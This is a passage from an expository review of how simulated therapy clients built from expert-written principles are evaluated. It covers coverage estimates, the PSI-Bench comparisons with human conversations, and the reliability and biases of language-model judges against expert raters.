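In Roleplay-doh, experts mostly write principles in response to something the client has just said, so they usually write one about a fault only if it occurs while they are watching. A counselor who is always kind to Dana won't discover that she reacts the same way to cold remarks as to kind ones. If she would recover too quickly in the second half of an hour-long session, a counselor who stops after 30 minutes won't see it.

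The resulting list partly reflects one model's faults. If GPT-4 never has Dana diagnose herself, her creator is unlikely to write a principle against it. Another model might have her do so constantly without lowering its adherence score on that list.

Experts also recognize qualities that they haven't put into words, which may be why one counselor's favorite reply had ranked only third on adherence. In the 40 difficult cases from that comparison, Roleplay-doh's full checking procedure lost to unchecked GPT-4 on adherence in two cases but overall in six. So in at least four cases, the majority preferred the unchecked reply overall even though it hadn't won on adherence. Consistency with the conversation could explain these cases, since the full procedure lost on consistency in four. If it doesn't, the experts were responding to something that neither the principles nor the consistency rating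 covered, and their written reasons might show what it was.

### Estimating coverage

A list's coverage has no exact value, because nobody has a complete inventory of relevant behavior to compare the list with. But it is possible to estimate how easily a small panel would miss a known theme. If a share *p* of counselors would write a principle on that theme, the chance that *n* counselors all omit it is:

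(1 − p)ⁿ

Three of the 25 counselors wanted a client who doesn't seek solutions, so *p* is 0.12. The chance that a panel of five would miss the theme is 0.88⁵, or about 53%. A panel would need 24 counselors to have a 95% chance of including it.

This estimate is rough because it rests on only three counselors. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, so the chance of missing the theme could be anywhere from 15% to 88%. The formula also assumes that the panel resembles the original counselors and that its members work independently. If only one counselor in 25 would raise a theme, five counselors would miss it 82% of the time, and another group of 25 would miss it 36% of the time.

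Leaving out a rare theme may be right for a particular client, since most creators didn't want it. It becomes a problem when researchers combine a few experts' lists into a general checklist. A panel of five experts would include the principle about seeking solutions 96% of the time, but the opposite principle only 47% of the time. Raters using a checklist with only the first principle could mark down a client who just wants someone to listen.

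Researchers can also estimate coverage from replies that experts reject. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of tools for checking language models' output, did this with automatic checks. It defines coverage as the share of outputs a person graded as bad that the checks also fail, and the false failure rate as the share of good outputs that the checks fail.

In a test with 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, four checks based on criteria a person had selected caught 73% of the bad ones. Nine checks from a fully automatic tool had lower coverage, catching only 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions.

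The same method would work for Dana. Counselors could read 100 of her replies and reject any that seemed wrong, for whatever reason. If they rejected 20, and 12 of those broke at least one of her principles, coverage would be 60%. The other eight could help the counselors decide which principles to add.

### Comparing simulated clients with people

Human conversations can reveal faults that no expert thought to mention. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) took 1,398 conversations about depression from Liu and colleagues' dataset, along with the profile of the person seeking help in each. They gave each profile to a simulated patient and had the patient talk to an AI therapist for up to 16 turns. Seven language models played the patients using two methods, Roleplay-doh and PATIENT-Ψ. PATIENT-Ψ builds a patient around a structured account of their beliefs, thoughts, emotions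 and behavior, based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

Hoang and colleagues compared the simulated patients with the people on five measures:

- Progress: whether each message describes a problem, starts to reflect on it, shows a new understanding, or is filler.
- Emotional tone: whether each message is positive, negative or neutral.
- Vocabulary: how long a stretch of text runs, on average, before repetition lowers the ratio of different words to total words to 0.72.
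- Length: the average number of words per message and per sentence.
- Markers of depression: absolute words such as "always", words linked to low mood, and hesitations such as "um".

The people averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and method. The simulated patients also recovered too early. In each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were still describing problems, but the simulated patients had mostly stopped by about the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were becoming much more positive. Between 30% and 50% of the people's messages were neutral at any given turn, but almost none of the simulated patients' messages were neutral after the first turn.

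The simulated patients were also too alike. Their vocabulary scores had a standard deviation of 7 to 10 points within each combination of model and method, compared with 24 among real people. No principle for a single patient could address this, because each patient's vocabulary may be plausible on its own.

Hoang and colleagues converted each measure to a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means a match with the people, and averaged the five scores. The length score is the smaller average divided by the larger one, as a percentage, so averages of 64 and 18 words give a score of about 29.

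| Model | Overall score, PATIENT-Ψ | Overall score, Roleplay-doh | Words per message, PATIENT-Ψ | Words per message, Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 52.1 | 142 | 215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.7 | 47.8 | 81 | 127 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.3 | 51.7 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.6 | 55.7 | 144 | 123 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.3 | 45.4 | 98 | 92 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.2 | 38.7 | 109 | 239 |
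| gpt-oss-120b | 46.6 | 33.3 | 121 | 319 |

PATIENT-Ψ did better with six of the seven models and essentially tied with the other. Larger models weren't reliably better, and gpt-oss-20b did better than the larger gpt-oss model with both methods. The ranking of the 14 combinations of model and method was the same in a second run, and changing the AI therapist moved none of them by more than two places. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

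The benchmark probably tested Roleplay-doh without its main component, the expert-written principles, so the ranking isn't good evidence against them. For Roleplay-doh, Hoang and colleagues follow the setup of Liu and colleagues, who put the patient's profile in the prompt and ran the checking procedure on every reply. Neither paper describes giving the model principles from counselors. PATIENT-Ψ, by contrast, received accounts of each person's thinking, which a model had extracted from the human conversations using PATIENT-Ψ's own method.

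The missing principles could explain some of the extra length. More than half of the original creators asked for concise replies, and most of their clients became briefer. Without such a principle, the checking procedure might even make replies longer, because one of its sample criteria is to answer every question in the therapist's message, and the AI therapist often asked several at once. This explanation is untested, but rerunning the benchmark with the counselors' principles would be a simple check.

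Expert principles probably wouldn't close the whole gap, though. In the original Roleplay-doh study, replies generated with them still averaged 120 tokens (very roughly 90 words), about five times the average in the human conversations. A rater can answer Yes to "Is the reply concise?" without knowing how short people's messages tend to be.

The human conversations aren't a perfect standard either. About two-thirds of them (923) are chats between crowdworkers, one seeking help and one giving it. The rest are transcripts of counseling sessions and motivational interviews. Hoang and colleagues describe the collection as acted or crowdsourced, not authentic therapy, and participants didn't have to have a diagnosis of depression. Someone paid to type in a chat window may write less than a client would, so 18 words isn't a target for Dana, though it would be surprising if real clients typed 319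 words at a time.

To check the ranking, Hoang and colleagues recruited 20 professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers. They read a patient's profile and the original human conversation, then chose the more realistic of two simulated ones. Groups of five judged 60 pairs in total. The majority agreed with the benchmark's order about 92% of the time (Cohen's kappa = 0.82), although the professionals agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa = 0.43).

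This result supports the benchmark less than the 92% suggests. The two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, which made the choice easier. The professionals also saw only the first three patient messages, too few to show most of the early recovery. They could judge length and polish, but the human conversation they had just read may have made short messages seem more realistic.

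One of the published examples shows that the benchmark also has gaps. All five professionals preferred the same conversation. One explained that it matched the patient's fear of losing their children, while the patient in the other conversation talked about an unrelated office job. None of the five measures covers whether a patient fits the profile, so a simulator could get a high score while playing someone who doesn't.

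### What novices learned from highly rated clients

Practice with clients that experts consider ready for training may still not teach what it is supposed to. Louie and colleagues' 2025 randomized trial used three Roleplay-doh clients, played by GPT-4o, that outside counselors had rated at least 6 out of 7 for readiness as training partners.

Each of the 94 novice counselors talked to the first client for 10 minutes, practiced with the second for 20, and talked to the third for 10. The researchers randomly assigned some novices to practice without feedback. The others could get AI feedback on each message they sent during practice, with a suggestion for a better one. Language models trained on experts' labels then assessed the novices' messages in the first and last conversations. The table shows the change in the share of messages, in percentage points, with asterisks for statistically significant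 results.

| Type of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good use of empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 15* |
| Good reflections of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7* | 2.3 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions (a decrease is better) | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.4 |

The 15-point difference in empathy is good evidence that feedback helped, because both groups met the same clients in the same order. It is less clear how much of the 9.6-point fall came from practicing without feedback, since the last client was less forthcoming than the first. The trial had no group that trained without AI clients and none whose clients lacked principles, so it can't show whether this practice is better than role-play with a classmate, or what the principles contributed.

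High ratings for training readiness don't guarantee that practice alone will improve a novice's skills. Novices who practiced alone didn't seem to notice the problem. Their confidence in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings rose by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale, while their use of empathy fell. At first they ranked themselves 11.6 percentile points below their actual performance on these skills, but by the end they ranked themselves 5.7 points above it.

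A rater could have given these clients full marks for adherence without noticing that their principles didn't cover how to respond to empathy. An extra principle might help, such as "Open up a little when the counselor accurately describes how you feel." Louie and colleagues suspect that a more responsive client would be enough to discourage a bad habit, but that novices need explicit feedback to learn a better habit. The trial didn't include such a client, so this remains a guess.

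The clients' almost instant replies would have been harder to fix with principles. Several novices felt rushed, and one forgot the client had already said the therapy was court-ordered, and asked about it again. In a transcript without timestamps, this would look like carelessness.

### Adding to the list

The easiest way to fill gaps in a list of principles is to ask a language model for more criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, eight of nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. The ninth got some criteria that nobody could judge from the text, such as how quickly the model responded.

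Generated criteria need pruning. In one medical example from *Rubricon* (2026), a model added ten criteria for judging answers about lidocaine, and a later step kept seven. The scores were closest to those from a physician's own criteria after the pruning. In another example, the pruning also removed criteria that every answer met. Removing those criteria makes sense for ranking answers, but it would be a mistake for a simulated client like Dana, because she may break a principle after the next model update even if she always follows it today.

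In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the model lists the requirements of a task, notes which criterion checks each one, and adds a criterion for the most important unchecked requirement. The new criterion must be able to fail while all the existing ones pass. For Dana, "Is she reluctant to believe praise?" would nearly always pass or fail together with her principle about doubting encouragement. "Does she still have trouble sleeping at the end of the session?" could fail while both of her principles pass, so it would increase coverage. An expert still has to approve such additions, because the model may be wrong about how clients behave.

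Clinical theory can supply subjects that an expert might not raise in a short session. PatientAct's rules for trust and resistance, for example, come from theory. Liu and colleagues based their first profiles on the symptoms of depression in a standard psychiatric manual and on established categories of distorted thinking. Ten experts then talked to the resulting clients, reviewed the profile entries and approved 80% of the entries.

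Following the experts' comments, Liu and colleagues removed three entries as ambiguous or redundant and added four: marital status, counseling history, and the severity of suicidal and of homicidal thoughts. The list still lacked two items the experts had asked for, the duration of the depression and the current treatment, because Liu and colleagues couldn't reliably extract them from their conversations.

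Free-text comments can reveal gaps that a fixed rating form would miss. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model compares experts' comments with existing criteria. It strengthens the wording of some criteria and adds new ones only where the comments reveal a gap. If two counselors wrote that Dana "got better too fast" and no principle covered recovery, the model could propose one.

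*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests whether the current criteria predict what experts comment on. When a prediction fails, a model can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates. Roleplay-doh might have benefited from merging, since it turned repeated complaints into several nearly identical principles.

### When the criteria change during grading

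Experts often discover what they want only while grading. The nine practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* graded GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out well-known people and organizations from tweets. They needed criteria for this, but one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." They had to grade answers to find out what their criteria were.

The study calls this "criteria drift" and describes two forms of it in the same five practitioners. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's output. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require this of only most items. Another form of inconsistency is harder to spot in the grades, as when one practitioner twice marked an answer as bad, despite not believing it was, to stay consistent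 with earlier grades.

Later researchers have built revision into their methods. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model adds criteria as new errors appear during training, including some against needless detail. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who compared their own judgments of a chatbot with scores from an LLM judge. The experts disagreed with some scores, and their criteria became more descriptive during the review.

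Adding a principle, such as one about how quickly Dana recovers, makes the list cover more. Reinterpreting an existing principle can instead raise Dana's score without any improvement in her replies. Suppose a counselor has read fifty replies in which Dana gratefully accepts praise, and then sees "Thanks, that really helps, I guess." The counselor may judge it doubtful enough to pass because the others were worse, and the standard would then have shifted toward what the model usually does.

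Any change to the list also makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. If 45 of Dana's first 50 replies pass, but only 35 of the next 50 pass after her creator adds a third principle, she may have behaved the same way throughout. The rater would have to grade the first 50 again using all three principles to find out.

It is safer to develop the list on one set of conversations and then use it unchanged to rate new ones. Mixing in a few replies from the first set would show whether the raters had started to interpret the principles differently. Raters could still comment on anything the list misses, and those comments could be used in the next version.

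## Language models as raters

Expert ratings take time and money. For *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), which tested the simulator built around patients' beliefs, researchers paid each of 33 participants $60 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes. The 20 practitioners among them produced 40 conversations with the simulated patients. The benchmark by Jang and colleagues requires 12,800 conversations (eight models, 320 cases and five runs of each), so they use an LLM judge for scoring. Some studies use both kinds of rater. Shin and colleagues, for example, had psychologists rate a sample of conversations and then had an LLM judge apply the same criteria to many more.

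This works only if the judge's scores mean roughly the same thing as the experts'. Recent studies differ sharply on whether they do, and the answer seems to depend on the criterion.

### What the judge receives

The judge in *TherapyGym* rates AI therapists. It gets a complete ten-turn conversation, a written scale for each skill and safety category, and sample utterances that illustrate each skill. It returns 11 skill scores from 0 to 6 and four yes/no safety flags. A judge of principle adherence would also need the client's description and principles. Without them, it could assess whether Dana, the invented night nurse, sounds like a plausible client, but not whether she matches what her creator wanted.

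The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to take the number it writes. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, the result is 3.6, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty.

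### Four simulators and two sets of raters

Sabour and colleagues had people and a model rate the same kinds of simulated client using the same written guidelines. They compared PatientAct with three other simulators: PATIENT-Ψ; AnnaAgent, which adjusts the client's emotions during the session; and ConsistentMI, which tracks how receptive a client is during motivational interviewing. Each of the four simulators played 40 clients for 15 turns each, producing 160 conversations in total.

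Ten people with backgrounds in psychology rated 80 of the conversations, with three people rating each one, and they didn't know which simulator had produced it. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 conversations. The table gives the people's average first and GPT-5.4's second, on a five-point scale. The last row shows a version of PatientAct without the steps for choosing the client's emotional reaction, behavior and form of resistance before each reply.

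| Simulator | Coherence | Disclosure pacing | Resistance | Emotional authenticity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.37 / 4.35 | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 4.17 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| PATIENT-Ψ | 3.98 / 4.40 | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.83 / 4.12 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.90 / 4.03 | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.55 / 4.03 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.57 / 4.20 | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.73 / 3.33 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
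| PatientAct, stripped down | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.75 / 4.75 | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.65 / 4.35 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

Human raters scored PatientAct above the other three simulators on all five criteria. GPT-5.4 scored PatientAct highest only on emotional authenticity and realism. It scored PATIENT-Ψ highest on coherence and pacing, and ConsistentMI highest on resistance.

People and GPT-5.4 agreed less on individual conversations than on averages. Krippendorff's alpha among the people ranged from 0.41 to 0.53, but the rank correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was only 0.09 to 0.37. The correlation was lowest for coherence, pacing and resistance, the three criteria on which people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which simulator was best.

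Noise in the human ratings can't explain correlations this low. If each person's score is the conversation's real quality plus an independent error, and single raters have a reliability of 0.41, then the average of three has a reliability of about 0.68 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A judge that measured real quality perfectly would correlate with that average at about 0.82, the square root of 0.68, and with a single person's scores at about 0.64.

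The stripped-down version of PatientAct is the most worrying case for a developer. People scored it below the full system on all five criteria, including by 0.84 points on resistance, and the difference was statistically significant on four. GPT-5.4 scored it higher on all five, but only by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and none of these differences was significant. The firmer conclusion is therefore that GPT-5.4 failed to detect a decline that was clear to people. It did better with two other reduced versions, scoring both below the full system on every criterion, as people did.

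Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favor text close to its own default style, since GPT-4o, from the same family, played the clients in all four simulators. But a general preference for the family would have raised all the scores, so the explanation works only if some simulators preserve more of GPT-4o's usual style than others. Nobody tested the explanation with a judge from another family.

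The sample transcripts suggest that GPT-5.4 may have been rewarding a style in which clients explain themselves well. In the session with the elderly woman who twice changes the subject, PATIENT-Ψ's version of her describes "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn and proposes her own solutions by the seventh. Such early disclosure should lower a client's score under the pacing guidelines, yet GPT-5.4 gave PATIENT-Ψ an average of 4.60 for pacing. However, one session can't explain an average over 40 sessions.

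### An earlier reversal

*PATIENT-Ψ* reported a similar result in 2024, with models that are now outdated. Twenty practitioners compared its patient simulator with a plain GPT-4 patient and found the simulator much closer to real patients. One said that talking to the plain version was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist." The researchers then gave the transcripts and the same questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The experts had rated the simulator's realism at 4.10 out of 5, but GPT-4 rated it 3.53 and Llama 3 rated it 3.06. Unlike the experts, both models rated the plain GPT-4 patient as more realistic.

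GPT-4 was much better at identifying what a patient had conveyed. It picked the correct situation from five options 97% of the time and the correct behaviors 84% of the time. It also identified emotions and broad core beliefs about as accurately as the experts.

In 2024, GPT-4 rated the plain patient higher than the more guarded PATIENT-Ψ. In 2026, GPT-5.4 rated PATIENT-Ψ higher on pacing than the still more guarded PatientAct. The judges and questions differed, but both times the more forthcoming client got the higher score. This is a serious problem for principles about hesitancy or withholding, because the judge may be most lenient toward clients that are too forthcoming, the fault experts most want to remove.

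Models have also had trouble identifying who is speaking, which is a more basic part of the task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, asked people and models which character was speaking in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. People were right 90.8% of the time, and the models available then did clearly worse.

### Judges that agree with people

Other studies found close agreement between language models and human raters. In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3 and two graduate students with psychology-related training rate 522 counseling dialogues on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.675 between the two students and higher between Gemini-3 and each student, at 0.770 and 0.877. All three raters ranked the AI counselors in the same order.

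A model can agree with each person more than the people agree with each other if its scores contain less random error. Under the same simple assumptions as before, a perfect judge would agree with each student at about the square root of 0.675, or 0.82, and the model's figures, 0.770 and 0.877, are on either side of that. Their product should then equal the students' agreement with each other, and it does, at 0.675. For each of the four criteria, the product is also within 0.02 of the students' agreement.

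Taken at face value, this means that Gemini-3's scores reflected almost everything the two students' ratings had in common and added hardly any error, which would be remarkably good. The same pattern could arise if the students had started from the model's scores and changed some of them, but Yang and colleagues describe the ratings as independent. Even if they were, the model's scores would also reflect any mistakes the students shared.

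The result may not carry over to simulated clients, because the raters were judging counselors. A good counselor is clear, warm and responsive, much as developers train language models to be, but a realistic client may be none of these. The guidelines were also strict, requiring raters to quote evidence, give a 3 when there was little to go on, and avoid inferring anything the dialogue didn't state. Yang and colleagues call the model a complement to human raters rather than "a drop-in replacement," partly because it scored one of the three counselors 0.17 points lower than the first student did.

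*From Facts to Insights* (2026) evaluates role-playing agents, so it is closer to simulated clients. On 200 queries, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. The paper also reports over 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, but this figure is based on the average deviation between their scores, not on how often they gave the same score.

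### Agreement with an average

A judge model can also seem better than a human rater when researchers compare it with an average or majority label. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts' agreement with each other on endorsement of the user's view had a kappa of only 0.40, but two judge models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the experts' scores. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the models are better than the experts, since averaging removes some of each expert's error.

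If kappa behaves like a correlation, a third expert exactly as noisy as the first two would agree with their average at about 0.48:

0.40 / √((1 + 0.40) / 2) = 0.48

That expert would appear to beat the 0.40 between the first two without being any better. A fairer test compares each expert with the majority of the other experts, and the judge with an expert majority. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) used this test on replies from two AI therapists, one specially trained and one not. On overall preference, excluding ties, the judge matched the clinicians' majority 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a single clinician. On safety, the judge matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

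The judge scored 70.3% by choosing the trained therapist every time. A rule that always picked that therapist without reading the replies would have scored the same, so Cohen's kappa was 0. A developer could still learn from this result that the trained therapist is usually preferred, but not in which cases it isn't.

### One question at a time

Splitting principles into yes/no questions helped the experts in Qin and colleagues' study agree with one another. Huynh and colleagues used the same expert ratings to test whether splitting also helps a model agree with people. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

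| How the model rated | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions, each in a separate prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions, all in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Yes/no questions did no better than the overall score for either model. The two kinds of rating aren't strictly comparable, but the last two rows use the same questions, and the difference between them is large. When the models got all the questions together, their answers leaned heavily toward Yes.

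In Roleplay-doh's self-checking step, GPT-4 answers every question about a draft in one call, and Yes is always the desirable answer. This arrangement may have let through drafts that separate calls would have caught. With separate calls, though, a client with ten principles would need ten calls for every reply instead of one.

Examples helped in some cases. Huynh and colleagues had models rate student essays on one criterion at a time, with three sample essays and extra context in the prompt. GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice in one essay task rose from 0.439 with all the criteria in one prompt to 0.554 with this method. For Llama, adding the samples and context to the separate prompts significantly lowered agreement on three of the five criteria in that task. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore work worse for another. Both models are old, so the effects may differ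 in size for newer ones.

Splitting the judgment helped more in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), which tested whether judges can assess how well a reply fits a persona. On the harder of its two tests of personality traits, a Llama judge scored 0.04 on a strict measure of accuracy when asked for an overall judgment, and between 0.55 and 0.61 when it assessed task, stance or style separately. Splitting the judgment seems worth trying for role-play, but the results have to be checked against people's judgments each time.

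### 880 raters for the same interviews

Changes in a judge's setup can also raise or lower its scores without much effect on how it ranks the cases. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Each rater estimated depression severity from 189 recorded interviews. The participants had also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire on which a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

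The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the participants explained 10.5%. No participant got the same verdict from every rater. One participant had a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cutoff, but half of the 880 raters screened that person positive.

Many of these raters ranked people well. Lin measured this with the AUC, the chance that a rater scores a random participant with a positive screen above a random participant without one. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random still disagreed on 40% of participants. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but Qwen would flag 24 out of 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

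Two judges could agree about which of Dana's replies are worst but set different thresholds for a passing reply, so that one reports 90% adherence and the other 60%. Pass rates from different judges are therefore not comparable unless researchers have checked each judge's threshold.

Lin used 40 participants whose questionnaire results were known to adjust each rater's cutoff so that it flagged the right share of them. Among the other participants, this raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and reduced disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%. The rest of the disagreement remained because the raters also ranked people differently.

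The largest model had about 21 billion parameters, and the raters answered without writing out their reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better. Because no clinicians rated the transcripts, the study can't show whether people would have agreed more.

### When one model family writes, checks and grades

In Roleplay-doh, GPT-4 played the client, wrote the questions and checked the answers. If GPT-4 is biased toward grateful replies, it may write one, omit a question that would rule it out, and then pass it. Human experts made the final comparison in that study, so they could still catch the error. If a GPT model were the final judge, the same bias could affect every stage. The problem also extends to measures that look purely statistical. In PSI-Bench, for example, a model labels patients' progress.

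Language models used as judges favor answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions with the authorship hidden. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Both groups ranked the same answers, so better quality can't explain the gap. Seven of the eight judges also favored their own answers when given no list of criteria, so the criteria weren't the only cause.

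Explicit criteria don't remove models' bias toward their own outputs either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On coding tasks, the judges favored their own outputs even over others that were about equally predictable to them, so a preference for predictable text, one proposed cause, doesn't fully explain the bias. On health questions, the bias left after accounting for predictability was very small.

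Using a judge from another family reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them, even when the two aren't related. Models from different families can also miss the same thing, so adding another model doesn't necessarily help. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and three models from different companies labeled 95 conversations in which simulated emergency patients talked to AI doctors. The models' majority vote on whether the AI had given in to the patient matched the physicians almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. But the majority vote was never "avoidance", a label that one physician gave to 5.3% of conversations and the other to 10.5%.

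### Checking a judge before using it

Researchers first need a sample that experts have rated without seeing the judge's scores. It should include ordinary replies chosen at random and extra replies likely to contain faults. In *What Users Cannot See*, researchers used one judge's scores to find enough examples of a rare behavior and kept the other judge's scores out of the selection. A sample chosen only by the judge under test would be misleading because it would contain few of the failures that judge misses. Researchers should also adjust the judge's prompt on one part of the sample and test it on another.

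Agreement between the judge and the experts should be reported separately for each principle and each dialogue convention. A judge may be reliable at rating whether Dana's replies are short but useless at rating whether she doubts encouragement, and an average would hide this. For each criterion, the judge's agreement with the experts should be compared with how well one expert agrees with the others. If the judge does about as well, it can rate that criterion, and people can keep rating the rest.

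Planted errors can test a model judge just as they test a human rater. In a study of simulated patients by Shawon and colleagues, the judge's agreement with people was 0.93 on medical facts overall but 0.77 on facts the researchers had altered (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall). People also disagreed more about the altered facts. For Dana, the planted errors should include fluent, insightful replies that reveal too much, since judges have tended to score such clients highly.

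A model shouldn't be the only check on the planted errors. *CompliBench* (2026) used a model to check that altered replies really broke a written guideline, and a review of 100 of its verdicts found 16 disagreements. Relying on that model alone might have left about one in six labels wrong.

The detection and false alarm rates can then correct the judge's overall count:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

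Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies. The estimated failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%, rather than the 10% flagged. About 467 of the flagged replies would be false alarms, so a person should check the flagged replies before anyone rewrites Dana's principles. The correction assumes that the judge catches natural failures as often as the planted ones in the test, which may not be true if the planted ones are more obvious.

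The second judge, from a different family than the model playing Dana, should rate the same sample. Replies on which the two judges disagree are good candidates for expert review, but the experts should also read some on which they agree, in case both judges make the same mistake. Rewording the questions is another easy check. In Lin's study, raters whose scores stayed stable when the questions were reworded tended to be more accurate, while consistency among a rater's eight symptom scores was unrelated to accuracy.

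These results apply only to the exact judge that researchers tested. When Lin ran the same Qwen model in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. A team that switches to a newer judge halfway through a project therefore has to repeat the comparison with experts and rate the earlier conversations again before attributing a change in Dana's score to Dana rather than to the new judge.
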